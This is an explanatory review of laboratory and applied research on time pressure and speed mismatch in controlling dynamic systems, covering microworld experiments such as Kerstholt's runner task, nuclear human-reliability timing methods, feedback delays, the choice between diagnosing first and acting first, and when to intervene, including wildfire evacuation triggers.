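# Time pressure and speed mismatch in human control of fast dynamic systems

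## Microworlds, time pressure and system speed

Dynamic decision making is the control of a system that keeps changing while the person in charge decides what to do. Fire chiefs do this, as do doctors treating deteriorating patients and chemical plant crews dealing with a spreading fault. Any of them can choose the right remedy and still fail because the situation has changed by the time the remedy takes effect. Under time pressure, the time left before harm is short compared with the time a person needs to deal with the problem. A speed mismatch occurs when the person regularly needs more time than is available.

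Psychologists have measured the effects of time pressure and speed mismatch in the laboratory since the 1980s. Their work is relevant to control rooms, cockpits and partly automated cars, and more recently to the supervision of AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking many actions on their own, such as running code or sending messages, often faster than anyone can follow.

### Dynamic decision tasks and microworlds

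In a classic decision experiment a participant chooses between two gambles, and the gambles stay as they are however long the choice takes. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer and his co-author Allard described a different kind of task in 1991, and Brehmer and Nahlinder (2004), in *Achieving what cannot be done*, list its four features:

1. The task requires a series of decisions.
2. The decisions depend on one another.
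3. The state of the task changes, both by itself and through what the decision maker does.
4. The decision maker must decide in real time.

Fighting a forest fire has all four features. A crew that the chief sends north cannot fight in the south ten minutes later, the wind may change direction regardless of what the chief does, and the fire keeps burning while the chief decides what to do.

Many training games lack the fourth feature. Größler, in *The Influence of Decision Time on Performance*, points out that most business simulators are event-driven. The simulation moves to the next month only when the player has entered every decision and pressed a button, so the player can take as long as they like. A clock-driven simulator poses a dynamic decision task in the full sense, because the month ends when the clock runs out, whether or not the player has finished. The program then continues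 with, for instance, the last decisions it received.

A microworld is a computer simulation of a changing system that a person tries to control in an experiment. Researchers use microworlds mostly because real emergencies happen once, to different people in different conditions, so nobody can tell how the same crew would have managed if a fire had spread half as fast. In a microworld, a researcher can give forty people the same simulated fire, change only its speed, and log every command. This control requires what *The Use of Microworlds to Study Dynamic Decision Making* calls "some unavoidable sacrifice of realism".

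Much of the evidence on system speed comes from three microworlds. Kerstholt used the first at the Dutch research institute TNO for *Decision making in a dynamic task environment* (1992). The participant watches a graph of a runner's fitness, which ranges from 100 down to 0, when the runner collapses. Some declines come from dehydration, overheating or an overloaded heart and call for water, cooling or rest. Twice as many are harmless and pass on their own. The participant can ask for readings to find out which kind of decline it is, but each reading takes time.

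In NEWFIRE, a forest-fire simulation, the participant plays a fire chief with eight firefighting units and a map of 18 by 18 squares. Squares turn red as the fire spreads with the wind and black as the units put it out. The chief has to save the base in the middle of the map and as much of the forest as possible.

The water plant is a set of tanks joined by pipes. Water arrives at times and places the participant cannot foresee, and they have to pump it through the tanks before a series of deadlines. No more than five pumps can run at once, and turning a pump on or off causes a delay for cleaning. In *Learning Under High Cognitive Workload*, Lerch, Gonzalez and Lebiere (1999) used an early version called Pipes, which they modelled on mail sorting in the United States Postal Service, with pumps in place of sorting machines.

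### Deadlines, system speed and workload

External time pressure comes from an imposed deadline, such as the end of an examination. Kerstholt defines internal time pressure as the speed at which the system itself develops towards some negative consequence. When Kerstholt wrote, researchers had studied only the external kind. They had found that people in a hurry process information faster, take fewer risks, give more weight to negative information and use simpler decision rules that do not trade one consideration off against another.

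Those findings do not necessarily apply to a system that changes while the person is deciding. In a static task with a deadline, time runs out but the problem stays the same. In a dynamic task, the person can act, gather information or wait. Waiting can help, because the problem may resolve itself or become clearer, but it also lets the danger grow. Kerstholt's example is the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew detected an approaching aircraft in 1988 and could not easily identify it as military or civil. Waiting a few more minutes would have given the commander more information, but it would also have brought a possible attacker closer. The commander shot down the aircraft, which turned out to be an airliner.

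Größler makes the same distinction for simulators, between external time pressure and pressure from the system itself. A game leader who allows thirty minutes for a session puts players under external pressure, but they can still spend ten of those minutes on a single decision and hurry through the rest. Players can't divide their time this way when the simulation's clock runs by itself. The deadlines in the water plant are part of the system, because they arrive as the simulation runs and any water still in the tanks when one expires counts as lost. Lerch and colleagues therefore raised the time pressure by running the same events in 8 minutes instead of 24.

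Speed alone does not create time pressure, however. Größler reports a small exploratory study with a predator-prey game, in which players tried to keep two animal populations stable by shooting one or the other. Each period lasted 1.6 seconds for one group and 0.8 seconds for the other. The group with the shorter periods did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant, and neither group reported particular stress. Größler warns that the study was not rigorous and suggests that players may get bored when an easy task runs slowly. A simpler reading is that both groups had enough time to make such an easy choice. If so, doubling a system's speed matters only when it leaves people with little more time than they need.

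Workload, a separate factor, is how much a person has to attend to at once. Gonzalez, in *Task Workload and Cognitive Abilities in Dynamic Decision Making*, calls it excessive when satisfactory performance requires more mental resources than the operator has. Her experiment with the water plant shows how a researcher can vary speed and extra work separately. One group practised with 24-minute trials. A second had the same events compressed into 8 minutes. A third kept the slow pace but also had to watch two warning lights and four gauges and answer radio messages addressed to their own call sign.

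Some researchers doubt that the load from extra tasks differs much from the load from a fast system. Hendy, Liao and Milgram (1997), in *Combining time and intensity effects assessing operator information processing load*, propose that load results directly from the ratio of the time needed to process the information to the time allowed for the decision. They tested the idea in a simulation of air traffic control. On this view, a second task and a faster system do the same harm, since one increases the time needed and the other reduces the time allowed. The ratio is useful, but the distinction still matters, because taking away an operator's gauges and radio does not slow down a system that is too fast, and a person with only one dial to watch can still be too slow for it.

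### Available time and required time

The ratio needs two quantities. Available time runs from the first sign of trouble until harm can no longer be prevented. Required time is what a person needs to notice the trouble, diagnose it, decide and act, plus the time the action takes to work. Time pressure rises as the first shrinks towards the second, and a speed mismatch is the condition in which, as a regular matter,

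required time > available time.

Nuclear engineers have the most developed version of this comparison, because they have to estimate in advance whether a control-room crew will manage in an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, set out one method in a 2022 guide known as IDHEAS-ECA. It breaks a crew's task into detection, understanding, decision making and the execution of the action, with coordination between teams as a fifth function where several are involved. The analyst then works out two probabilities. Pt is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. Pc is the chance that the crew has time enough and makes a mistake all the same. The overall chance of failure is

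P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).

If a hypothetical crew has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake and a 10 per cent chance of running out of time, its probability of failure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5 per cent. Even if better training in diagnosis eliminated mistakes, the crew would still fail 10 per cent of the time.

The NRC method also treats a shortage of time separately from the feeling of being rushed. The calculation of Pt assumes that people work at their normal pace. Felt urgency counts toward Pc as one of the factors that make mistakes more likely, and multitasking is a separate factor there. The guide notes that a crew's sense of urgency may not match the real situation.

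Both the time available and the time a crew needs can vary. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, an overview by an NRC engineer, reports that crews differ widely in how long they take, especially on short control-room tasks. In one set of response times, the 95th percentile was as much as six times the median. At that ratio, a task that takes the typical crew 10 minutes takes one crew in twenty an hour or more. Jefferson, Coles, Baweja and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, therefore argue that using a single estimate of each time can hide the risk. A plant that allows 20 minutes for a task that typically takes 10 may still give its slower crews too little time.

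Available time is even harder to determine, since it usually ends when a physical quantity crosses a threshold, such as the water level in a steam generator reaching the main steam line. Operators partly set this deadline themselves, because their actions along the way, such as adjusting the flow of feedwater, change when the threshold is crossed. Chang advises using fixed values in conventional analyses until someone develops better guidance, which shows how rough the comparison remains even in an industry that has worked on it for decades.

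In a microworld the experimenter sets the system's speed, so the comparison becomes exact. Suppose a participant in the runner task asks for no reading until fitness has dropped to 25. Waiting makes sense because, by Kerstholt's calculation, every harmless decline has reversed by then, so a graph still falling at 25 means real trouble. The line falls at a constant rate, so the time left is the fitness divided by that rate. Kerstholt used rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 points a second, which leave 50, 25 and 12.5 seconds.

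Kerstholt assumes, based on a pilot experiment, that a reading takes 5 seconds and a treatment takes 10. Each reading covers one of three possible causes, so the participant may find the right one on the first, second or third attempt.

| Fall in fitness per second | Available time | One reading and treatment (15 s) | Two readings and treatment (20 s) | Three readings and treatment (25 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
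| 0.5 points | 50 s | in time | in time | in time |
| 1 point | 25 s | in time | in time | too late |
| 2 points | 12.5 s | too late | too late | too late |

At the middle rate, three readings and a treatment take exactly the 25 seconds available, and Kerstholt counts the runner as lost. One decline in three is physiological, and one in three of those needs the third reading, so this policy loses the runner in one decline out of nine. At the fastest rate, two points a second, it loses every runner who is really ill, which is one decline out of three. The same policy is perfectly safe at half a point a second, so the losses come from the speed of the decline and not from foolish play.

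An alert participant could save 5 seconds by skipping the third reading, since two negative readings leave only one possible cause. That would be enough to rescue the runner at the middle rate, but the participant would have no measurement from which to work out the dose. At the fastest rate, even this shortcut takes too long. The participant has 12.5 seconds, which is only enough time to choose a treatment blind. This takes 10 seconds and has a one in three chance of being the right treatment.

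Three readings and a treatment take 25 seconds in all. To have time for them, the participant must start while fitness is still above 12.5 at the slowest rate, above 25 at the middle one and above 50 at the fastest. The reserve a person needs therefore grows in proportion to the speed of the system. The required time does shrink a little, since Kerstholt's participants worked faster as the rate went up, but people cannot halve it each time the system doubles in speed.

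### Three kinds of delay

In most real systems, an action takes effect some time after the person completes it, rather than immediately, as we have assumed so far. The fire simulation is a convenient way to show why.

The time constant is the time a system takes to respond once an action has begun to affect it. For the fire task, Brehmer and Nahlinder include both the time firefighting units take to reach the fire and the time they take to put it out. In their first experiment, a unit crossed one square every 20 seconds and needed another 20 to get ready on arrival, so a fire five squares away burned and spread for two minutes before the first unit could start on it. One unit was enough for a fire one or two squares from the nearest crew. A fire five or six squares away needed four, because the number that would have been enough when the chief sent them would be too few when they arrived.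 The units also had to be placed on the squares that would be burning by then.

Dead time is the interval between a command and the start of its execution. For example, the chief orders a unit out, but it stays where it is for some minutes, perhaps because its crew is still loading the truck. Delayed reports slow the information going from the system back to the person. If a unit has put its fire out but the report arrives late, the chief may send help that is no longer needed.

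All three reduce the margin between available time and required time. The time constant and dead time lengthen required time, because the fire keeps spreading until water reaches it. A late first report shortens available time, because some of it passes before the chief knows there is a fire.

The three kinds of delay are not equally easy to notice. The chief can watch a unit move slowly across the map while the red squares multiply, so the time constant is visible. The screen does not directly show dead time or late reports. The chief sees only a unit that does not move, or a fire that seems to keep burning, and has to infer why. Brehmer and Nahlinder suggest that this may explain why participants in earlier fire experiments coped with time constants but had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports.

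Delay and speed are separate properties of a dynamic system. *Dynamic Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Bjurström and Bakken, 2022) describes Brehmer's 1992 list of the features that make dynamic tasks hard, which includes rate of change and feedback delays as separate items, along with features such as complexity and feedback quality. A central-heating system changes slowly and responds late, while a bicycle changes fast and responds at once, yet most people find the bicycle much easier to keep steady. An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of speed must therefore hold the delays constant, and vice versa.

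### What the method can show

The great strength of microworlds is that they let researchers compare how people perform the same task at different speeds. When the same events run at two speeds, or the same graph falls at three, and people lose more runners or more water at the higher speed, speed is the likely cause. Field reports of accidents can rarely support this conclusion, because fast emergencies also tend to be strange and frightening.

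Researchers make microworlds practical for experiments by leaving out parts of the real task. Lerch and colleagues had built a realistic simulation of the mail-sorting job, but people took too long to learn it, so the laboratory work used Pipes, which could be taught in about an hour. Kerstholt showed participants the runner's overall fitness as a single line, although a real trainer would have to infer it from several signs, because the experiment was about strategy rather than skill in reading symptoms. In the fire experiments, the forest was uniform, and a spotter plane reported every fire accurately and immediately. Participants in all three tasks were mostly students, and in Kerstholt's second experiment a collapsed runner cost them five guilders.

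These simplifications may make people look either slower or quicker than they would be at work. A professional knows the system better than a student does after an hour's practice, and may need less time. But the graph and the spotter plane leave participants with much less to notice for themselves, and noticing can take up a good part of required time in a real control room. Even realistic equipment does not remove the problem, since Chang reports that error rates from nuclear training simulators differ from those in other sources, such as maintenance records, by more than analysts can neglect. The time people take in a microworld is therefore a poor guide to the time an operator would take at work. It is safer to generalise about how performance changes as the system speeds up, though the case is stronger for tasks that resemble the simulation.

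## Diagnose first or act first: the judgment-action dilemma

In *Decision making in a dynamic situation*, Kerstholt (1994) describes two ways of dealing with a system that is getting worse. With a judgment-oriented strategy, a person gathers information to find the cause before acting. With an action-oriented strategy, the person tries an action at once, watches its effect, and tries another if it fails. In Kerstholt's example, a physician with a sick patient can order tests to find out what is wrong, or prescribe antibiotics straight away and see whether the patient improves.

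The terms come from Kleinmuntz and Thomas (1987), in *The value of action and inference in dynamic decision making*. Acting first makes sense only if the system responds while there is still time to use what it reveals. Someone choosing between two gambles gets a single try and must do all the thinking beforehand. A physician who sees the patient again in two days can learn from a failed treatment, much as from a test. Bakken (1989), in *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games; Using Performance as a Measure*, recounts an argument by the psychologist Hogarth that this may be why people rely on simple rules of thumb. In a continuous task, it can be better to make many decisions and adjust them to the feedback than to work out one complicated decision in advance.

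When a system is fast, a person who diagnoses first may finish too late to treat the problem, while one who acts first may run out of time before reaching the action that works. Speed makes it more important to get the first action right, because there may be no second one, but it also leaves less time to work out what that action should be.

### What acting first is worth

Kleinmuntz and Thomas asked participants to cure simulated patients who had an unknown disease. They varied two features that should affect how well trial and error works. One was a decision aid that made a patient's response to treatment easier to interpret. The other was the risk of the treatments, since a riskier treatment leaves less chance to recover from an earlier mistake. Both features affected performance, but most participants did not act first even when doing so would have given better results.

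To call this a mistake, a researcher has to know how well each strategy would have done. Kleinmuntz had worked on that problem in *Cognitive Heuristics and Feedback in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (1985), which used a similar medical task to compare computer models of rules of thumb with two benchmarks, a statistical optimum and random trial and error. An action-oriented strategy need not be random, since a sensible person tries the most likely cure first.

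*Learning effects on strategy selection in a dynamic task environment* (Kerstholt, 1994) made the same kind of comparison using a version of the runner task in which everything had a price. Participants could ask only whether the runner had each of four symptoms, and the answers only made some causes more likely, whereas a reading in the 1992 version could identify the cause outright.

| Cause of the decline | Share of declines | Cure | Red | Feeling sick | Tired | Thirsty |
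|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism problem | 30% | drink | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Temperature problem | 10% | cool | 90% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Circulation problem | 10% | rest | 10% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| False alarm | 50% | none needed | 20% | 10% | 50% | 30% |

A false alarm always ends by itself when fitness reaches 50, so if fitness falls below 50, the runner is ill. Each question about a symptom costs 0.50 guilders, each treatment 1 guilder and each collapse 5 guilders. A cure earns 2.50 guilders.

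Kerstholt wrote a program that played this game using either strategy. When diagnosing first, it checked all four symptoms, calculated the most probable cause and applied the matching treatment. If fitness kept falling, it moved on to the next most probable cause. When acting first, it tried drinking, cooling and resting in that order, without checking symptoms. Each symptom check took 1 second and each treatment took 5. Kerstholt ran each strategy 5,000 times in each of six conditions, which combined declines lasting 25, 12.5 or 8.3 seconds with intervening when fitness fell to 75 or 50. Acting first earned more money in all six. Intervening at 50 was also better than intervening at 75, because the program then spent nothing on false alarms.

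The reason lies in the prices. Once fitness has fallen past 50, only the three real causes remain, and the chance of a metabolism problem is 60 per cent. Suppose there is time for all three treatments. Someone who acts first then needs one treatment in 60 per cent of cases, two in 20 per cent and three in 20 per cent, which averages

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 treatments.

A perfect diagnosis would reduce the number of treatments to one, saving 0.60 guilders on average. The four questions cost 2 guilders and, by Kerstholt's probabilities, raise the chance that the first treatment is the right one only from 60 to about 75 per cent. Even a participant who asks all four and cures the runner at the first attempt loses 0.50 guilders (2.50 − 2 − 1). Someone who acts first loses that much only in the worst case, when the third treatment is the one that works.

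The program diagnosed wastefully by asking four questions, when a person could ask just one. The best single question at this stage is whether the runner is red, because a yes makes a temperature problem the most likely cause and so changes which treatment to try first. Asking it reduces the average number of treatments from 1.6 to 1.38. This saves 0.22 guilders, but the question costs 0.50, so acting first is still cheaper, though by much less than when all four questions are asked.

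### The fastest decline

This arithmetic assumes there is time for three treatments, which was not the case at the highest speed. When fitness fell to zero in 8.3 seconds, only 4.2 seconds remained once it had reached 50, less than the 5 seconds the program needed for a single treatment. The table below shows how many treatments fit in each of Kerstholt's six conditions, assuming the runner survives only if a treatment is completed before fitness reaches zero.

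| Length of decline | Starting fitness | Time left | Treatments that fit, acting first | Treatments that fit after four questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 s | 75 | 18.8 s | 3 | 2 |
| 25 s | 50 | 12.5 s | 2 | 1 |
| 12.5 s | 75 | 9.4 s | 1 | 1 |
| 12.5 s | 50 | 6.3 s | 1 | 0 |
| 8.3 s | 75 | 6.2 s | 1 | 0 |
| 8.3 s | 50 | 4.2 s | 0 | 0 |

On this strict reading, a program that started at 50 in the fastest condition would have lost every runner who was really ill. Half of all declines were real and each collapse cost 5 guilders, so the average loss would have been at least 2.50 guilders per decline. Kerstholt's chart of the results appears to go no lower than a loss of 1.50 guilders. Starting at 75 would also have been better, because it left time for one treatment, yet Kerstholt reports that 50 was the better starting point. The program must have credited some treatments that were still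 under way when the runner should have collapsed. Kerstholt does not explain the rule it followed.

The result for the fastest decline is therefore weaker than the other five, but its direction is probably correct. Four questions take 4 of the 4.2 seconds, which would disadvantage the program that diagnosed first under almost any rule. Kerstholt also points out that allowing 5 seconds for a treatment and 1 second for a question already favours diagnosis. Real participants seem to have been quicker than the program. Even in the worst-performing group, roughly three-quarters or more of the runners who needed treatment recovered, which would have been very hard at 5 seconds a treatment.

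The dilemma is clearer at the middle speed. From a fitness of 50 there are 6.3 seconds left, enough for one treatment, or for one question and one treatment. A mistake now costs much more than a wasted guilder, because the runner collapses and the participant loses both the 5 guilders and the 2.50 that a cure would have earned. Asking about redness raises the chance of a cure from 60 to 66 per cent. The extra 6 percentage points are worth 0.45 guilders, so the question almost pays for itself when there is time for only one treatment. It was clearly a bad buy when there was plenty of time. If the decline is any faster, there is no time to ask first.

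### Training and time pressure left the strategy unchanged

Forty students at the University of Utrecht then played the game. All first learned which symptoms went with which causes, taking about 205 practice diagnoses on average. Half then practised the full task for 15 minutes without seeing how much money they had. The other half practised for 30 minutes with a running total displayed, so that they could learn which way of playing earned more. Within each group, half the participants faced thirty 25-second declines and half faced thirty 8.3-second ones.

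Kerstholt expected both longer training and greater time pressure to lead people to act first. In earlier experiments, each participant had faced several speeds and might have settled on one strategy that worked tolerably at all of them. In this experiment, each participant faced only one speed and could choose the best strategy for it.

Neither prediction came true. Participants acted first in 50 per cent of declines under both low and high time pressure. The share was 47 per cent after short training and 53 per cent after long training, a difference about as large as one extra person in a group of twenty always acting first. Despite these even averages, most participants used one strategy throughout. Fourteen of the forty never asked about a symptom, sixteen always asked first, and ten varied. With so few people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest shift in strategy,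 but it is very unlikely to have missed the general move towards acting first that Kerstholt predicted.

Time pressure did change how participants carried out their strategy, as they took less time between the last question and the treatment. When the decline was fast, those with short training also tended to choose treatments that fitted the symptoms less well, although this effect was just short of statistical significance. Kerstholt suggests that combining several uncertain clues puts a heavy load on working memory, and that practice reduces the load.

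The longer training still helped. Everyone began with 100 guilders, and the well-trained group finished with 97 on average, compared with 84 for the others. But a participant who always waited until 50 and then acted first, with time for all three treatments, could expect to finish with about 113.50. Thirty minutes of practice with the money in plain view made people better at using their existing strategy but did not lead them to a better one.

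Kerstholt credits part of the gain to better questions, because well-trained participants more often began by asking whether the runner felt sick. Feeling sick is the most informative symptom at the start of a decline, when the main uncertainty is whether the runner is ill. Asking about it is much less useful once fitness has fallen below 50. By Kerstholt's figures, a metabolism problem is then the most likely cause whether the answer is yes or no, so the runner should drink first either way, even if the answer removes a lot of uncertainty.

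### Why people ask first

An even split was unusual in this series of experiments. In Kerstholt's experiment, reported in February 1994, thirty students faced declines at all three speeds. They asked for information first in 79 per cent of the slowest declines, 74 per cent of the intermediate ones and 72 per cent of the fastest, a fall that was not statistically significant. Kerstholt estimates the figure for the earlier work as a whole at about 75 per cent.

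Kerstholt offers two reasons why acting first became more common in June. First, the June participants practised the full task for at least 15 minutes, whereas earlier participants practised only until the experimenter thought them ready. Second, in the symptom training, earlier participants learned only whether their diagnosis was the best one given the symptoms. The June participants also learned what had really been wrong, so they could see that the best diagnosis was often mistaken. If the second explanation is right, people rely less on diagnosis once they learn how unreliable it can be.

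The preference for diagnosing first may come partly from the experiments themselves. Kerstholt notes that participants who have just practised matching symptoms to causes may take that as a hint about how to play. The February report also suggests that diagnosing before acting seems more rational to people than trial and error. A later suggestion is that people recognise the task as a diagnosis problem, apply the general approach they associate with such problems, and adapt by working faster within it. These explanations are compatible, and none of the experiments separates them. Professional training also consists largely of learning to diagnose, so the same hint may be present in many real jobs.

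*The effect of information costs on strategy selection in dynamic tasks* (Kerstholt, 1996) tested whether diagnosing first was a sensible response to prices, since a treatment cost more than a question. The study varied the cost of information relative to action, but acting first was the most profitable strategy in every condition. Participants diagnosed first when information was relatively cheap and acted first when it was relatively expensive. People can therefore use the action-oriented strategy, but they keep diagnosing at prices where acting first would earn more.

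Kerstholt suggests two explanations for this. One is that people find it difficult to weigh the cost of a piece of information against how much it helps them tell the causes apart. This is plausible in the runner task, where it takes a lot of arithmetic to show that a question about redness is worth 0.22 guilders. The other is that people neglect time. The price of a question in guilders is visible, but asking it also takes a second in which the runner gets worse, and no charge for that second appears on the screen until the runner collapses.

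### When there is no time for a second attempt

The main advantage of acting first is that a person can correct a mistake. Kerstholt and Pieters (1994), in *A comparison of decision making behaviour*, tried to measure how much this helps at different speeds. They gave 36 students the same diagnosis problem in one of two forms. Twelve looked after the runner in the usual way. They could see the fitness graph and try another treatment if one failed. The other 24 imagined that they worked at a first-aid post, where they saw no graph and made one diagnosis for each runner before a time bar filled up. Every student worked under three time limits of 16, 8 and 4 seconds.

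Participants who could watch the runner earned more overall, but their earnings fell as the time limit became shorter. Earnings at the first-aid post stayed about the same. At 4 seconds, the two groups no longer differed.

The participants with the graph earned their extra money despite thinking less carefully. They spent longer on the symptoms but chose treatments that fitted them less well. Kerstholt and Pieters interpret this as a reasonable saving of effort, since a person who can try again does not need to be right the first time. When time was short, these participants sped up more than the others, but their choices remained less accurate.

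The experiment suggests that time pressure reduces the combined value of two advantages the graph gave participants: they could try a second treatment, and they could wait to see whether a decline was a false alarm. Both take time, and in a decline that lasts 4 seconds, a person who waits until fitness reaches 50 has only 2 seconds left. The results do not show how much of the lost advantage came from fewer second attempts and how much from less time to wait.

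The experiment also did not compare people who acted first with people who diagnosed first. Participants with the graph asked about as many symptoms as those without it. They were using a judgment-oriented strategy and could fall back on trial and error if the diagnosis was wrong. This combination may also be the most common one outside the laboratory, where a technician makes a quick diagnosis, tries the obvious repair and looks more closely if it does not work. A faster system is dangerous for such a technician because they may still be acting on the quick diagnosis when it is too late to correct it.

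Kerstholt and Pieters found that at the shortest time limit, participants with the graph began by asking whether the runner felt sick in only 17 per cent of declines, compared with 36 per cent at the longest. At the first-aid post, the share was 60 per cent. They regard the drop at the shortest limit as a breakdown in efficient search, caused by a conflict between waiting for the graph and starting at once. Some of the drop may have been sensible, because people who wait until the false alarms have passed have less reason to ask about sickness. But these participants also asked more often whether the runner was tired, a question that reveals almost nothing about the cause, so hurry probably explains part of the change.

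### When acting first is better

Acting first works best when actions take little effort and are reversible, possible causes are few, and feedback is quick and easy to read. The runner task meets all of these conditions, at least at the slower speeds, so its results don't support acting before thinking as a general rule. Changing one condition at a time shows how much each matters.

In the runner task, a wrong action costs 1 guilder and the runner loses time, but is otherwise no worse off. If the wrong treatment also did some harm, a mistake would cost more. With time for all three treatments, asking about redness would become worthwhile once a mistake cost more than about 2.30 guilders. Asking all four questions would be better than asking none once a mistake cost more than about 6.40 guilders. Acting first can therefore remain the better choice when mistakes cost somewhat more, but a moderately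 harmful treatment is enough to justify one well-chosen question.

The number of possible causes matters because trial and error eliminates them one at a time. Suppose a machine has sixteen equally likely faults, each with its own repair, and that a question takes 1 second and an action 5, as in Kerstholt's work. Trying the repairs in turn takes 8.5 attempts on average, or 42.5 seconds. If each question reliably rules out half of the remaining faults, four questions identify the right one, and the questions and repair together take 9 seconds. With 25 seconds available, a person who acted first could try five repairs and would have a 31 per cent chance of success, whereas a person who asked first would succeed every time. Greater speed in such a system therefore favours asking first, as long as the questions are quick and reliable.

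Acting first can still make sense with sixteen possible causes if one is much more common than the others. The runner has only three real causes to consider, and one of them accounts for 60 per cent of real declines, which also helps a great deal. If a single fault caused 90 per cent of the machine's breakdowns, the best plan would be to try that repair first and diagnose only if it failed.

Acting first works less well when feedback is slow, because the person has to wait before deciding whether to try something else. In the runner task, fitness rises as soon as a treatment works. If the effect took another 10 seconds to appear, each failed attempt would take 15 seconds instead of 5, and a participant who started at 50 in the slowest decline would have time for only one treatment. A participant in a hurry might give the second treatment before the first had shown its effect. If the runner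 then recovered, the participant could not tell which treatment had worked. The fire chief faces a similar uncertainty because of dead time. Kerstholt and Pieters report that misreading feedback, especially delayed feedback, was one of the main reasons for poor control in earlier research on dynamic tasks.

Fast feedback can mislead too. A participant who gives the runner a drink at a fitness of 55 and sees the line turn upwards at 50 may conclude that the drink worked, although half of all declines are false alarms that would have ended there anyway. Similarly, many infections pass without treatment, so feeling better after three days of antibiotics does not show that the prescription was correct. This mistake may not harm a single patient, but a physician who learns from many such recoveries could become confident in a treatment that does nothing. Acting first therefore works best after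 false alarms have had time to pass, although waiting uses up some of the available time.

The dilemma is hardest when an action cannot be undone, as in Kerstholt's example of the *Vincennes*. The argument for acting first depends on having a second attempt. A runner who receives the wrong treatment can still receive the right one, but the commander could learn from the result of the missile launch without being able to use it to correct the mistake.

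Further diagnosis would not clearly have been the better choice, because if the aircraft had been an attacker, waiting could have led to a loss that was just as permanent. By Kerstholt's account, the decision came only after some minutes. The commander therefore diagnosed until time ran out and then acted on the best available guess, which is not acting first in Kleinmuntz and Thomas's sense. The case shows why neither strategy is safe when both acting and waiting can do permanent harm, but Kerstholt mentions it only briefly, as an illustration, and it cannot show how much time pressure contributed to the mistake.

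A person in that position may still be able to take smaller actions. A ship's commander can radio an aircraft or change the ship's course, and a physician can begin with a treatment that is easy to stop. The response may help identify the problem, and a mistake does little damage. These actions combine some advantages of both strategies, but they still take time. The commander has to call early enough for the pilot to answer and for the answer to change what the commander does.

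## Deciding when to intervene: waiting, false alarms and starting too late

How early a person has to act depends on how fast the system is changing. Anyone in charge of a system that is getting worse therefore has to decide when to act as well as what to do. Kerstholt treats timing as a separate decision, which for a process operator includes when to look for more information and when to step in. Waiting spares the operator from investigating disturbances that pass by themselves, but it leaves less time to act.

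### Levels and time remaining

The simplest rule is a level-based trigger, where a person acts when the system reaches a certain state, such as a fitness of 50 in the runner task. With a time-based trigger, the person acts when a certain amount of time remains, such as 30 seconds before the runner collapses. The choice between these rules matters only when the system's speed varies, as it does in the runner task.

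| Fall in fitness per second | Time left at a fitness of 50 | Fitness when 30 s remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 100 s | 15 |
| 1 point | 50 s | 30 |
| 2 points | 25 s | 60 |

Since three readings and a treatment take 25 seconds, a participant who always starts at a level of 50 has 75 seconds to spare at the slowest speed, 25 at the middle one and none at the fastest. The 30-second trigger leaves 5 seconds to spare at every speed, but it is harder to use because the participant has to judge how fast the line is falling and know how long the readings and treatment will take, whereas a level can be read off the graph.

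A time-based trigger also leads to more unnecessary investigations when the system is fast. At the slowest speed, the participant can wait until fitness falls to 15, by which point every harmless decline has reversed. At the fastest, they must start at 60, while most harmless declines are still under way, so they investigate many that would have reversed on their own. No trigger avoids this, because a fast enough system leaves no time to wait and see whether the trouble is real.

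Wildfire researchers have applied the time-based rule to evacuations. *Quantifying dire evacuations in case of wildfire using trigger boundaries* (Kalogeropoulos, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) draws a line around a community where the time left before the fire arrives equals the time people need to leave. If a town needs three hours, the boundary lies 3 kilometres out for a fire advancing at 1 kilometre an hour, and 12 kilometres out for one advancing at 4 kilometres an hour. A fixed rule to leave when the fire is 5 kilometres away would give the town five hours in the slow fire but only 75 minutes in the fast one. *WUI Fire Evacuation and Sheltering Considerations*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST for places where houses meet wild land, also compares available and required time, and treats both as liable to change during the fire.

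Even an immediate evacuation order can come too late. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues treat both the time people need to leave and the time before the fire reaches them as uncertain. From these they calculate a safety factor, which is 1 when there is no risk of people being trapped and 0 when people are certain to be trapped. For the 2018 fire at Mati in Greece, which killed 104 people, the factor was well below 1 from the moment of detection, so an order given then would probably have been too late for some residents.

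### The price of asking early

Kerstholt calculated the disadvantage of starting early in the runner task by comparing two extreme strategies. A cautious participant takes readings at fitness levels of 75, 50 and 25, while a patient one waits until 25 to take a reading.

Two declines in three are harmless, and the cautious participant spends 10 seconds on two readings before each of these ends. The real declines need one, two or three readings, with equal probability, and a treatment. The expected time per decline is therefore

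1/9 × 15 + 1/9 × 20 + 1/9 × 25 + 2/3 × 10 = 13.3 seconds.

The patient participant spends no time on harmless declines, which halves the expected time to 6.7 seconds. Kerstholt calculated that the cautious participant never loses a runner, while the patient one loses none at the slowest speed but one in every three declines at the fastest. It makes sense to be patient when the system is slow and cautious when it is fast, and Kerstholt predicted that people would do this.

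A cautious participant can prevent every collapse, but at the fastest speed must take the last reading when fitness is a little above 30, because at 25 there is too little time for both a reading and a treatment. This is easy enough, but it leaves almost no slack.

### Late starts at three speeds

Twenty students took part in Kerstholt's first experiment. Each dealt with four real declines and eight harmless ones at each speed. They could ask the runner how she felt, which took 2 seconds, or take an exact measurement, which took 4. The student who lost the least time overall won 50 guilders. A second group of twenty did the same task for money, starting with 30 guilders and losing 5 for each collapse, 0.50 for each measurement and 0.25 for each answer from the runner. They earned 2.50 for each correct treatment, minus a penalty if the dose was wrong.

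| | 0.5 points a second | 1 point a second | 2 points a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real declines handled successfully, first experiment | 95% | 88% | 78% |
| Real declines handled successfully, second experiment | 97% | 87% | 76% |
| Time from the decisive reading to treatment, first experiment | 12.7 s | 11.0 s | 7.8 s |
| Time from the decisive reading to treatment, second experiment | 13.3 s | 9.5 s | 8.7 s |

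Participants worked faster when the runner declined faster, without dosing less accurately. But the time they took to choose and give a treatment fell by little more than a third, while the available time fell by three quarters.

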